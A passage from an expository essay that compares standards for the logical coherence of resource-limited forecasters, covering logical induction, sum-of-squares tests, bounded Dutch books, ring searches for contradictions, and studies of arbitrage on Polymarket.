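The argument is harder to apply to a forecaster weaker than the traders. Suppose a forecaster spends the same fixed amount of computation on every question, however long the series of questions gets. The traders' time grows with *n*, so some of them will eventually find patterns that the forecaster could never have found. By the first step of the argument, losing to them shows no fault. A defender of the standard has to reply that the user should choose a smaller class of traders. The forecaster also needs more time than any single trader in that class, because a trader can spend all its time on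 two claims while the forecaster has to price every claim. A fair class therefore contains only strategies that the forecaster could have checked together in the time it had. For many forecasters, that means a short list of simple rules.

### Whether the fault lies in the beliefs or the bets

Even an avoidable loss might show only that the reasoner bets badly. Someone who knows that a sentence is either a theorem or a contradiction, but has no idea which, may reasonably be 50% confident in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this person may also know that 50 cents is not a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect beliefs to bets by arguing that beliefs "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone makes them. The encyclopedia objects that beliefs do so only in combination with preferences,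 so a sure loss cannot show that the beliefs alone are defective.

Limiting the traders removes part of this problem, including the worst mismatch between belief and betting. Posting zero for "this digit is a 7", instead of an honest 10 cents, made sense only because the bettor knew the digit. Suppose instead that the traders cannot predict the digits either, and that the reasoner prices a new digit each day for 1,000 days. If it posts zero, a trader takes a free share every day and collects about $100. If it posts 10 cents, the trader pays $100 for the same shares and on average makes nothing, so the honest price is now also the safest.

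The remaining assumption is that a probability is a price at which the reasoner would both buy and sell. The definitions behind the logical induction criterion include this assumption without an argument for it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an argument that depends less on money. They list properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience, such as becoming coherent in the long run, giving about 10% probability to each possible value of an unpredictable digit, and avoiding extreme probabilities without proof. They designed logical inductors to have two of the listed properties, computability and resistance to efficient bettors, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion measures something about belief, especially since Good, Savage and others had proposed many of these properties decades earlier. The longer list in the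 original paper also includes properties that logical inductors lack, including efficiency. Another is Haim Gaifman's condition that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances, which no computable reasoner can combine with coherence in the limit.

### Coherence with what has been proved

The oldest alternative, in the spirit of the weaker conditions that Good and Hacking proposed, requires coherence only with the logical relations that a reasoner has already established. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Hacking's approach as letting a statement be more probable than what it implies until someone proves the implication.

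This is stricter than logical induction in one way, because prices that conflict with a proof are at fault from the day the proof is available, whereas a logical inductor may make any finite number of such mistakes. It can also require a lot of computation. If the reasoner's prices must fit some probability distribution over all the worlds that obey propositional logic and the proved statements, checking them is the NP-complete problem described earlier. A version that needs less computation would enforce only the relations that someone has explicitly written down.

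The older standard is much more lenient before a proof arrives. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Each day the reasoner assigns 10% to the claim that the program will output one of these numbers on a new input, and each time a proof eventually shows that the claim was true. The reasoner meets the older standard because it always corrects itself when the proof appears. It fails the logical induction criterion because a trader can buy a share for 10 cents, wait for the proof, make a profit of 90 cents, and repeat. The trader needs to know only that claims of this kind keep turning out true.

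The trader standard is better in this case, because a person who had seen a thousand such claims proved and still gave the next one a 10% probability would be reasoning badly.

### Testing every efficient hypothesis

The boundedly rational inductive agent of Oesterheld and colleagues also has to learn from experience, but the standard applies to its choices and its estimates of reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a known sum *x*, which changes from round to round, and a ticket that pays the value (0 or 1) of a remote binary digit of pi.

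One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly *x*. Its promise is always accurate, so the agent may reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, testing this hypothesis yields 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this bound toward one half. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of *x* and one half on average. It can do that only by nearly always taking the digit when *x* is below one half and the known sum when *x* is above it.

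In this example both standards lead to treating the digit as an even bet. They differ on contradictions that do not affect any decision. A forecaster that gives 60% to each of two rival parties in one election after another, forever, fails the logical induction criterion. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, the pattern matters only if it makes the agent miss a reward that an efficient hypothesis could have secured. They leave open whether a modified version of their standard could imply the coherence properties of logical inductors.

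Their standard seems closer to what matters for a system that acts, but it misses too much for a forecaster whose probabilities other people will use, because nobody knows in advance which decisions will depend on which forecasts.

### Consistency up to a fixed degree of proof

Computer scientists who study optimisation developed another standard that doesn't involve bets or traders. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) describes the style of proof behind it, which shows that a quantity is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* is never negative because it equals (*a* − *b*)². The *degree* of such a proof is the highest total power that appears in it. For a problem with *n* variables, the length of the proof grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of the degree, so a low fixed degree keeps the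 proofs manageable.

A *pseudo-distribution* of a given degree assigns an average value to every expression up to that degree and never assigns a negative average to a square. It looks like a probability distribution to anyone who uses only proofs of that degree, but there may be no real distribution with those averages.

Suppose a forecaster prices three yes-or-no claims at 50% each, and gives 75% to "these two claims have different answers" for each of the three pairs. With only two possible answers, at most two of the pairs can differ. A bettor can sell the forecaster three shares, each paying $1 if its pair differs, for a total of $2.25, pay out at most $2, and keep at least 25 cents. To apply the sum-of-squares test, let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ stand for the claims, with +1 for true and −1 for false. A 75% chance that two claims differ gives their product an average of −0.5. The average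 of (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)² is then 3 + 6 × (−0.5) = 0, and no other square of degree 2 has a negative average, so the prices pass. At 80% per pair they would fail, because the same average would be −0.6. At degree 4 even the original prices fail, because (1 + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃)² averages −2.

Passing the test has a precise meaning because low-degree proofs can derive exactly those properties that all low-degree pseudo-distributions share, as *A Ihara-Bass Formula for Non-Boolean Matrices and Strong Refutations of Random CSPs* (2022) explains. The test is also practical. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes how semidefinite programming, an efficient optimisation method, can search the space of pseudo-distributions, and credits the framework with many of the best results in algorithmic statistics.

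*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) interprets these objects as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. Suppose someone hides a group of 50 points, all linked to one another, in a random network of 10,000 points. The finished network determines which points belong to the group, so an omniscient observer would give each point a probability of 0 or 1. An observer who cannot find the group might start at 0.5% for each point.

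Unlike logical induction, this standard gives a definite verdict on a single day's prices, but it judges them by only one method of reasoning. An efficient trader can use the simple rule about three pairs and would exploit the 75% prices if they continued forever, yet those prices always pass the degree-2 test. If the Unique Games Conjecture, which Barak and Steurer discuss, is true, a restricted form of the method is as good as any efficient algorithm at estimating how many constraints can hold together, across a wide class of problems. That would make the restriction to one method less arbitrary. The test still would not learn from experience, so a forecaster that kept giving 10% to the slow program's outputs could pass every day until the proof arrived.

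### Bets that may never be settled

All these comparisons take ordinary coherence as the ideal that a limited reasoner falls short of, but bets on logic may not justify even that ideal. Suppose a share in a claim pays $1 only if someone eventually proves the claim, and let *φ* and *ψ* be two claims that exclude each other. A proof of either one is also a proof of "*φ* or *ψ*". If a share in "*φ* or *ψ*" costs less than a share in *φ* plus a share in *ψ*, a bettor can buy the first, sell the other two, and be sure of a profit.

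The reverse trade can lose money. If "*φ* or *ψ*" costs more than the separate shares combined, a bettor who sells it and buys them may have to pay $1 when someone proves the combined claim, but collect nothing because nobody ever proves which half is true. So the bets only show that the price of "*φ* or *ψ*" must be at least the sum of the separate prices, while classical coherence requires the two to be equal. The philosopher Brian Weatherson gives a Dutch book argument for probabilities based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false.

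The logical induction criterion gets the stronger rule by valuing shares by their payoffs in plausible worlds, where every sentence is either true or false whether or not a proof exists. That assumption comes from classical logic, and the bets don't support it. Anyone who rejects it for unprovable sentences of arithmetic has no reason to accept full coherence for them. The point hardly matters for an election, because the result will settle the bets on both parties.

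## Why the criterion by itself cannot grade a finite set of forecasts

An AI system could give absurd prices on all 500 questions in a forecasting test and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Excellent answers to all 500 would not show that the system satisfies the criterion either, because the criterion depends on an infinite sequence of prices and any real test covers only finitely many days.

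### The objection that the guarantee is only asymptotic

A guarantee is *asymptotic* if it describes only what happens eventually, as the number of days grows without limit. Critics of logical induction object that such a guarantee is too weak to pick out good reasoners. Exploitation depends on whether a trader's winnings are bounded, not on how large the bound is or how long the reasoner takes to correct the prices that the trader profits from. Similarly, a poor method of solving an equation, such as testing every fraction in an arbitrary order, would eventually get as close to the solution as desired.

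The guarantee also covers patterns only one at a time. For each pattern that an efficient trader could profit from, there is a day after which a logical inductor's prices follow it to within a given margin, but there may be no single day after which they follow all the patterns. In the known algorithm, trader number *k* joins the pool on day *k*, so on any given day infinitely many traders have not yet affected the prices. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after the first 10¹⁰⁰, the guarantee would no longer hold, but the prices through day 10¹⁰⁰ would be the same, so their quality cannot depend on the guarantee.

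Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the properties of their algorithm hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". For any logical inductor for arithmetic, the price of every theorem approaches $1, but they also prove that no program can compute, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1.

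If such a program existed, we could use it to decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof. The other looks for a broken deadline, a day on which a theorem's price would have to be above 99 cents (or 99.9 cents, and so on) but this sentence's price is not. A logical inductor's price for a sentence that the axioms don't prove settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for every such sentence. One of the two searches would therefore always finish and tell us whether the sentence is a theorem, but no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic.

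Defenders of logical induction reply that asymptotic results are common in theoretical computer science, and that the theorem is meant to show that a program can meet such a standard at all. They add that a single efficient trader can enforce many patterns at once, for example by checking a list of logical relations that grows every day. They also argue that a deadline covering all traders would be unreasonable, because however long the reasoner has been thinking, it will still price some true statement low, and some trader has that statement written into its program.

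The first reply is right about the purpose of the theorem, but it doesn't help anyone grade a forecaster. A bound of *n*¹² is also an asymptotic result, and it at least shows roughly how running time grows. The point about deadlines is more useful, because it suggests asking how much each trader can win in total instead of when it must stop winning.

### How much a trader can win

The known algorithm does bound each trader's winnings, and the bound follows from the steps of the proof. Suppose that from day *k* onwards, the losses of trader number *k* stay below *b* dollars in every plausible world. The copy of this trader with a budget of *b* dollars then makes all of the trader's trades in full, with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the pool. Let *G* be the trader's gain since day *k* in some plausible world.

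The whole pool gains less than $1. If every copy of every trader lost its entire budget, the weighted losses would add up to $2, and the copy in question accounts for *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of that. So

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × *G* − (2 − *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ) < 1,

which gives

*G* < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − *b*.

For trader number 20 with a budget of $3, the ceiling is $25,165,821. Copies of the same trader with larger budgets make the same trades, and counting them lowers the ceiling to about $12.6 million. But number 20 is very early in a list that pairs every program with every polynomial. For trader number 100 with the same budget, the ceiling is more than 10³¹ dollars even after counting the copies.

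Suppose there is a new election every day, and the deductive process has already established that the two rival parties cannot both win. A trader sells one share in each party whenever the reasoner prices both at 60%. It gains at least 20 cents each time and cannot lose money, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is trader number 20, its ceiling is about $3.1 million, which allows almost 16 million of these mistakes, or 43,000 years of daily elections.

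That figure is too pessimistic, because a trader with a sure gain can raise its stakes at any rate. Another efficient trader sells 2ⁿ shares in each party on day *n*. If that trader is number 20, one 60/60 election on day 24 would earn it over $3.3 million, more than the ceiling allows. So the algorithm cannot make this mistake on day 24 or later. A trader that wins only on average has to raise its stakes more slowly, because it can also lose.

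The guarantee can therefore be excellent or useless, depending on how early the relevant traders appear in the list. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the list's order. If it is ordered by program length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long may not join until around day 10³⁰.

### The trader with the answers built in

A deeper difficulty would remain even with a better list. Suppose a forecaster gave 50% to each of 100 questions whose answers are now settled. Some program contains all 100 answers. It buys a share wherever the answer is yes, sells one wherever the answer is no, and makes $50. It makes this profit even if the questions were about coin tosses, where 50% was the best anyone could do. At other prices, the program still gains on every question except those where the forecaster gave 100% to a claim that turned out true or 0% to one that turned out false.

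So if a forecaster failed whenever some efficient trader could beat it, only forecasters who had been certain and right about everything would pass. This standard is even more demanding than logical omniscience, because it also applies to coin tosses and elections.

Tightening the time limit does not help, because polynomial time restricts only how fast a trader's work may grow with *n*, and a fixed list of answers does not grow. Garrabrant and colleagues use stored facts in their own proofs. To show that the price of a theorem approaches $1, they use a trader that buys one share a day from day *s* onwards, where *s* is a day after which the theorem has been proved and the price stays too low. The proof needs only the existence of a program with the right *s* written into it, even if perhaps nobody could work out *s*. Stored facts are harmless over an infinite sequence, but they can account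 for all of a trader's success in a finite test.

An alternative is to count only guaranteed profit, given logical relations that the tester has stated. Profit made by the program with the stored answers then doesn't count, because its bets would lose in other outcomes that the relations allow. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test language models this way. They divide a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and ask a model for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from those ranges, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. With only four possible outcomes, linear programming (a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints) finds the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Returns over four days have 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, which is still a small problem.

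Limiting the bettor's computing power makes no difference in a test this small, because an ordinary computer could find any guaranteed profit that an unlimited bettor could. The test is de Finetti's standard applied to a list short enough to check completely, so bad forecasts can still pass it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

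Limiting traders to efficient ones makes no difference for a particular list of prices, even one so long that finding a Dutch book is infeasible. If a Dutch book exists against the list, some short-running program has the winning stakes written into it, so the statement "no efficient trader can make a Dutch book against these prices" is false even if nobody will ever find the stakes.

### The same puzzle in cryptography

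Cryptographers met this problem with *hash functions*, which turn a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Two different files that give the same string are a *collision*, and a good hash function is supposed to make collisions infeasible to find. But there are more possible files than strings, so collisions must exist, and for any particular hash function some short program prints one. Rogaway (2006) observes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that the only obstacle is that people may be unable to write that program down. The requirement that no efficient program outputs a collision therefore fails for every hash function, including those that nobody has broken.

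According to Rogaway, people mean that no efficient method of finding collisions is "known to man", which is hard to express in mathematics. The traditional solution is to define security for a large family of functions, each labelled by a *key*. The attacker's program is fixed before someone draws a key at random and gives it to the program, which has to find a collision for that key. A short program can store collisions for a few keys but not for all of them. Rogaway finds this unconvincing as an account of SHA-1, a widely used hash function, because the US standards agency that chose it never said it had drawn the function at random from a family.

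Rogaway's own solution keeps the single function and changes the form of the theorems. A conventional theorem might be that if an efficient attack on some signature scheme exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists. For a single function this is uninformative, because such a program exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway instead gives an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the scheme into a way of finding collisions, so anyone who knows how to break the scheme also knows how to find a collision.

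The same approach can be used to excuse a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each claim that the 2ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. A strategy that kept winning bets against this forecaster would also be a way to predict the digits, so nobody knows how to win as long as nobody can predict them. Conversely, anyone who calls a forecaster incoherent should list the winning bets, as one can when a linear program finds them. But the verdict then depends on what people currently know, and a forecaster may seem blameless only because nobody has thought of the right bets.

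### Four repairs

A tester with a finite set of questions can fix the traders before the questions are drawn, which serves the same purpose as the random key. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities on 100 questions are exactly right. A trader who chose a strategy beforehand, and who trades at most one share per question, gains nothing on average but may be lucky. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such luck, the chance of finishing more than about $12 ahead is no more than 5%. With 1,000 traders, the threshold for the luckiest must rise to about $22 to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%. If the tester includes a trader for every possible list of 100 answers, the threshold rises to about $60. A forecaster who said 50% on every question could then never fail the test, because no trader can make more than $50 against prices of 50 cents.

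Fixing a short list of traders also makes the pooling construction's guarantee much stronger. If the pool contains ten traders with equal weight and a budget of $1 each, it gains less than $1 in total. Any nine of the traders can lose at most $9 between them, so the tenth can never win as much as $10.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines the traders by the logical form of their bets. A bet counts only if it uses a limited number of claims, connected by one of a stated list of inference rules, and guarantees a profit. Stored answers don't help such a trader, because the bet must profit however the claims turn out. The computing limit also matters again, because for any fixed limit on the number of claims, a polynomial-time method can check every permitted bet, while checking full coherence is NP-complete. But a forecaster can pass this test and still be incoherent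 in ways that no permitted bet can exploit, so the result depends heavily on who chose the rules.

A tester who does not want to choose a list of traders can include every program and require longer ones to win more. A program *ℓ* bits long gets a 2^(−*ℓ*) share of the 5% allowance for luck. On 100 questions, a 10-bit program then has to win about $22, while a program that stores 100 patternless answers needs roughly 100 bits and would have to win about $60.

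The known algorithm would benefit from the same change. Suppose each program of *ℓ* bits joined the pool on day *ℓ* with weight 2^(−*ℓ*), and programs were encoded so that these weights add up to at most 1. If the trader that sells 2ⁿ shares on day *n* had a 100-bit program, the algorithm would rule out 60/60 elections from day 104 onwards, instead of after about 10³⁰ days.

Program length depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but an extra 100 bits can decide the result of a 100-question test. A tester who already knew the answers could design a language in which a one-bit command prints them all. The tester therefore has to fix both the language and the list of traders before the questions are fixed.

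Another option, closer to the original criterion, is to require a single program to win across a growing family of questions, such as elections with *n* candidates. A program of a few lines can sell one share in every candidate whenever the *n* prices add up to more than $1, and it works for every *n*, while a stored list of answers eventually runs out. Rogaway notes that hash functions without keys cause no difficulty in the corresponding setting, where one program has to find collisions for every output length, but prefers to avoid that setting because the hash functions people use have one fixed length. Forecasting tests have the same problem because they stop at some *n*, and a large enough program could have stored every answer up to that point. A tester can try a strategy on larger elections than its author had seen. Success there would be good evidence that the strategy generalises,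 but not proof that it would keep winning.

The last repair is to measure the rate of loss. A forecaster that prices every election at 60/60 loses 20 cents per election. A finite test can measure this rate, but it does not always match the result of applying the criterion. Suppose a reasoner makes the 60/60 mistake only at elections number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After *n* elections it has lost about 20 × √*n* cents. Its average loss per election approaches zero, but its total loss grows without limit, so it fails the criterion. A reasoner that makes the mistake in each of the first million elections and never again can pass the criterion, although any test during those elections would show a steady loss.

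Measuring a trader's rate of profit does not by itself solve the problem of a trader that has the answers stored, because that trader earns the highest rate. The measure has to be combined with a rule about which traders or which profits count. Andrews and Sarkar measure profit per unit staked and count only the profit a bettor can guarantee.

Each repair also makes the theorems about logical inductors less applicable to the test. Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked that property. If a test leaves out the trader that profits from swinging prices, for instance, a good score is no reason to expect the forecaster's prices to settle.

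## Finite classes of traders and what each can detect

Dragonevskiy divides the traders who bet by listed inference rules into levels. A trader of *level k* can combine at most *k* claims in one bet. At level 2, the rules cover a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two wordings. Level 3 adds groups such as "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". Higher levels add longer chains of reasoning.

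The trader can buy or sell at most one share in total, so a third of a share in each of three claims reaches the limit. A model passes at (*k*, ε) if no level-*k* trader can guarantee a profit above ε. If the forecaster gives 60% to each of two rival parties and the rules include "two rivals cannot both win", a level-2 trader can sell half a share in each party for a total of 60 cents, pay out at most 50 cents, and keep at least 10 cents. The forecaster therefore passes at (2, 0.10) but fails at (2, 0.05).

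Dragonevskiy proposes this as a definition of how well a language model understands a set of words. The definition is more ambitious than a forecasting test requires, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

The best guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the prices to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest change in any single price. In the election, the nearest coherent prices are 50 cents each, which lowers both prices by 10 cents.

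No trader can do better because, for any coherent set of prices, there is a probability distribution under which every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero. At the forecaster's prices, the average gain under that distribution comes entirely from the differences between the two sets of prices, so a trader limited to one share cannot gain more on average than the largest difference. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average gain, so it has the same limit. A standard minimax theorem proves that some trader reaches this limit. Dragonevskiy takes the result from earlier work.

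If a forecaster has coherent probabilities and rounds each to the nearest percent, no trader can guarantee a profit of more than half a cent per share. Rounding to the nearest 10% can raise that guaranteed profit to as much as 5 cents.

### The ladder theorem

Dragonevskiy's "ladder" theorem describes what happens as *k* grows:

- At level *k*, the best guaranteed profit is found by checking each permitted group of claims separately and taking the group that is furthest from coherence.
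- The profit never falls as *k* rises, and it reaches that of an unrestricted bettor when *k* equals the number of claims.
- For any fixed *k*, a polynomial-time method can check whether a model passes. Checking full coherence is NP-complete.

The first part follows from the result about distance, because a trader who bets on only three claims gains or loses only on those three. The second part holds because a level-4 trader can make every bet that a level-3 trader can.

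The third part follows from counting the groups. A list of 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. In a list of *n* claims, the number of groups of a fixed size *k* grows no faster than *n*ᵏ, and each group has at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, however long the list is. A checker can therefore solve one small linear program for each group. Full coherence sets no limit on group size, so checking it is the hard problem that Georgakopoulos and colleagues studied.

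The theorem needs two conditions. First, the checker must know which combinations of true and false are possible within each group. Working this out can be as hard as satisfiability if it depends on all the other claims in the list. Dragonevskiy avoids this problem by generating groups from templates, so the possible outcomes are known from the start. Second, the whole list must count as a permitted group for the top level to match an unrestricted bettor.

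### Three judges, five judges, nine judges

Suppose judges A, B and C each vote yes or no, and a forecaster gives a 90% probability that A and B vote differently, 90% that B and C do, and 90% that A and C do.

Betting on only two of these claims can't guarantee a profit, because any two can be true or false in all four combinations. The forecaster therefore passes at level 2 even with ε at zero. But at most two of the three claims can be true, as with the three pairs in the sum-of-squares example. A level-3 trader with a rule for this constraint sells one share of each, collecting $2.70 and owing at most $2. This guarantees a profit of 70 cents on three shares, or about 23 cents per share. The nearest coherent prices are two-thirds for each claim, about 23 cents lower.

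Suppose five judges sit round a table and the forecaster gives 90% to each claim that two neighbours vote on opposite sides. Going once round the table leads back to the first judge's vote, so the number of changes of vote between neighbours must be even, and at most four of the five claims can be true. A trader who sells a $1 share in each claim collects $4.50 and owes at most $4, a guaranteed profit of 10 cents per share. With nine judges, the trader collects $8.10 and owes at most $8, a profit of at least about 1.1 cents per share. With eleven, the trader would collect $9.90 but could owe $10, and the prices are coherent.

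Removing any single claim from one of these rings leaves the remaining prices coherent. A level-8 trader therefore detects no incoherence in the ring of nine.

### Few claims and fast searches

A trader can find such a ring without trying every group of nine. Selling a share in "A and B differ" at 90 cents amounts to buying a ticket on "A and B agree" for 10 cents. At least one pair of neighbours must agree in a ring with an odd number of judges, so a full set of "agree" tickets pays at least $1. The set costs 30 cents for three judges, 50 cents for five and 90 cents for nine.

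The trader can also mix tickets, buying "agree" for some pairs and "differ" for the rest. If the number of "agree" tickets is odd, at least one ticket must pay. All of them could fail only if the pairs that differ were exactly those with "agree" tickets, but the number of differing pairs round a ring is always even. To find a contradiction, the trader therefore has to find such a set that costs less than $1.

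A route-finding method does this quickly. *Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems* (Rehfeldt, Koch and Shinano, 2022) describes it for dividing a network into two sides, which has the same structure as judges dividing into yes and no. The method uses two copies of the network, with links between every pair of judges that the forecaster has priced. The length of a link within a copy is the price of that pair's "differ" ticket, and the length of a link between copies is the price of its "agree" ticket. A route from a judge to the same judge in the other copy must switch copies an odd number of times, so its length is the cost of a valid set of tickets. The trader finds the shortest such route from each judge and has a guaranteed profit if any costs less than $1.

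This takes polynomial time whatever the length of the ring. Earlier researchers had thought the method too slow for regular use, but Rehfeldt and colleagues made it practical, partly by abandoning any route once its total weight reaches 1. *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (Sontag, Choe and Li, 2012) addresses a similar difficulty in finding the most probable values of many linked variables. Existing methods checked a list of candidate rings, usually triangles, and so did poorly on networks with few short rings. The paper's search finds inconsistent rings of any length in time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the network.

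By comparison, 100 claims contain about 1.9 trillion groups of nine. Limiting the number of claims is therefore different from limiting computing time, and a fast trader can find contradictions that a low-level trader cannot.

The ring search also misses some contradictions. Suppose the forecaster gives each of the ten pairs among five judges a two-thirds probability of differing. Every ring passes, because the cheapest valid set of tickets costs exactly $1. But the most even split of five judges is three against two, so at most six pairs can differ. Selling all ten shares brings in $6.67 and pays out at most $6, which guarantees a profit of 67 cents, or about 6.7 cents per share. Any nine of the ten prices are coherent, so this contradiction appears only at level 10, although anyone who knows the six-pair limit can check it with one multiplication.

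Limiting the traders was meant to excuse only contradictions that the forecaster could not have found. The number of claims in a bet is a poor guide to whether the forecaster could have found the contradiction. If a forecaster can review all its forecasts before committing to them, the better class consists of named fast searches, such as the ring search and the counting rule for all pairs. The searches have to be named because "any fast program" would again include programs with the winning stakes written into them.

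A limit on the number of claims makes more sense when the system answers every question in a separate session and cannot compare its answers, or when some of the logical relations may be wrong. If one relation in fifty is wrong, and the errors are independent, a bet that depends on nine relations has about a one-in-six chance of including a wrong one. Small bets are also easier for a person to check.

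By asking more questions, a tester can sometimes let small traders exploit a long contradiction. Rehfeldt and colleagues explain that a link across a ring splits it into two smaller rings, and that the condition for the large ring is the sum of the conditions for the smaller ones. If the tester also asks about pairs of judges who don't sit next to each other at the five-judge table, two such links divide the ring into three triangles. Whatever the forecaster answers, the losses on the triangles add up to at least 50 cents, so at least one triangle must give a level-3 trader more than 5 cents per share.

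### Who finds the logical relation

The person who writes a test's questions usually also chooses how they are related, and that choice affects the score. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about two stocks on each of 50 dates, with 14 events for each stock and 16 involving both. Including the questions about both stocks raised the measured incoherence. Extra questions can never lower a bettor's best guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore them.

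On Polymarket, people trade shares in claims about future events. Some of its markets list several outcomes of which exactly one can win, so the platform itself states how those claims are related. In practice, traders have to find relations between different markets themselves. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for both kinds of relation among 17,218 claims in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

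Those claims belonged to more than 10,000 markets, which make over 52 million pairs. Two markets with *n* and *m* claims also have 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations of true and false to consider. Saguillo and colleagues reduced the search in several steps:

- They compared only pairs of markets on the same topic with the same end date.
- In markets with more than four claims, they kept the four most traded and merged the others into "any other outcome".
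- A language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, listed the combinations of outcomes that could occur together.
- A program checked whether those combinations allowed a safe bet, and the researchers then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

Most of the work concerned the 305 political markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. They make 46,360 pairs. The model classified 1,576 as related, the program kept 374 of these, and only 13 survived the check by hand. Many of the rejected pairs had a weaker connection, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused different results, such as the popular vote and the electoral vote.

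The search could also miss relations. The model gave no usable answer for about a tenth of the election pairs, and the researchers hand-checked only the pairs that had passed the earlier steps. Their definition required a group of outcomes in one market to include the winner exactly when a matching group in the other market did. It excludes one-way implications, such as "wins by at least two goals" implying "wins", though these also allow safe bets.

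Saguillo and colleagues then estimated that users had made about $40 million from inconsistent prices. About $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" shares in the same claim, $29 million from the outcomes within one market, and about $95,000 from relations between markets, which were the only relations that anyone had to discover.

The $40 million is not all profit from Dutch books. The researchers treated a user's purchases within roughly an hour as one bet. Someone who bought "yes" at 40 cents and then "no" at 40 cents fifty minutes later had locked in 20 cents, even if the two prices added up to $1 at every moment. The researchers also counted bets that left out unlikely outcomes and would lose if one of them happened.

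Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter rules for the same year and found $291,424 in profit. They counted a profit only if the user had bought a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes, or had bought shares and converted them with Polymarket's tool within about ten seconds. They excluded profits from pairing "yes" and "no" shares in the same claim, because Polymarket displays both from a single list of orders. Even the $29 million for outcomes within one market is about a hundred times their total.

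Gebele and colleagues also distinguish whether a trade guarantees a payoff, which is all that matters for grading a forecaster, from whether a trader can complete it early. Polymarket's tool turns underpriced "no" shares into cash and "yes" shares at once, but a trader who finds underpriced "yes" shares has to wait for the result. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, the researchers found 36 episodes of underpriced "no" shares and 2,098 of underpriced "yes" shares. These counts fit the idea that prices stay consistent where profits are easy to collect, but they don't prove it.

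Contradictions between prices can disappear quickly when the relation between the bets is obvious. For example, a basketball team that wins by at least two points also wins the game. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) found 290 episodes in 173 games in which prices broke a relation of this sort and a bettor could profit. The median episode during play lasted 16 seconds. In about three-quarters of the cases, a bettor could trade only about 15 shares on average.

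Finding relations takes far more work when nobody knows in advance which markets are related. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, searched about 100,000 events on ten platforms, which make on the order of 10¹⁰ pairs. They compared only markets on different platforms, in the same category and with overlapping dates, and for each market kept the 20 with the most similar text. Language models then read the rules of the remaining pairs, which took about 200 million tokens (word fragments). Equivalent markets still typically differed in price by 2–4% after trading costs.

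Each way of narrowing the search also limits the relations it can find. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) gave a language model batches of at most ten contracts, so the model could not link contracts in different batches, however obvious the connection.

This matters for deciding whether a forecaster could have avoided a contradiction. Two questions may be easy to recognise as related when seen side by side, but very hard to find among ten billion pairs. A contradiction is therefore much more excusable if the forecaster answered the questions months apart, among thousands of others, than if it had both in front of it.

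### What a finite standard has to fix

A tester who wants to grade forecasters by guaranteed profit has to settle four things before seeing any forecasts:

- *Which traders count.* The tester has to list the permitted rules and either a maximum number of claims or the search methods. Adding a rule can turn a pass into a fail without any change in the forecasts, so scores are comparable only if the traders are the same.
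- *How to limit the stakes.* Dragonevskiy limits the number of shares. By that measure, the 60/60 election and the ring of five judges are equally bad, at 10 cents per share. Per dollar spent, they are far apart. "No" shares in the two parties cost 80 cents and return at least $1, a profit of 25%. The five "agree" tickets cost 50 cents and return at least $1, a profit of 100%.
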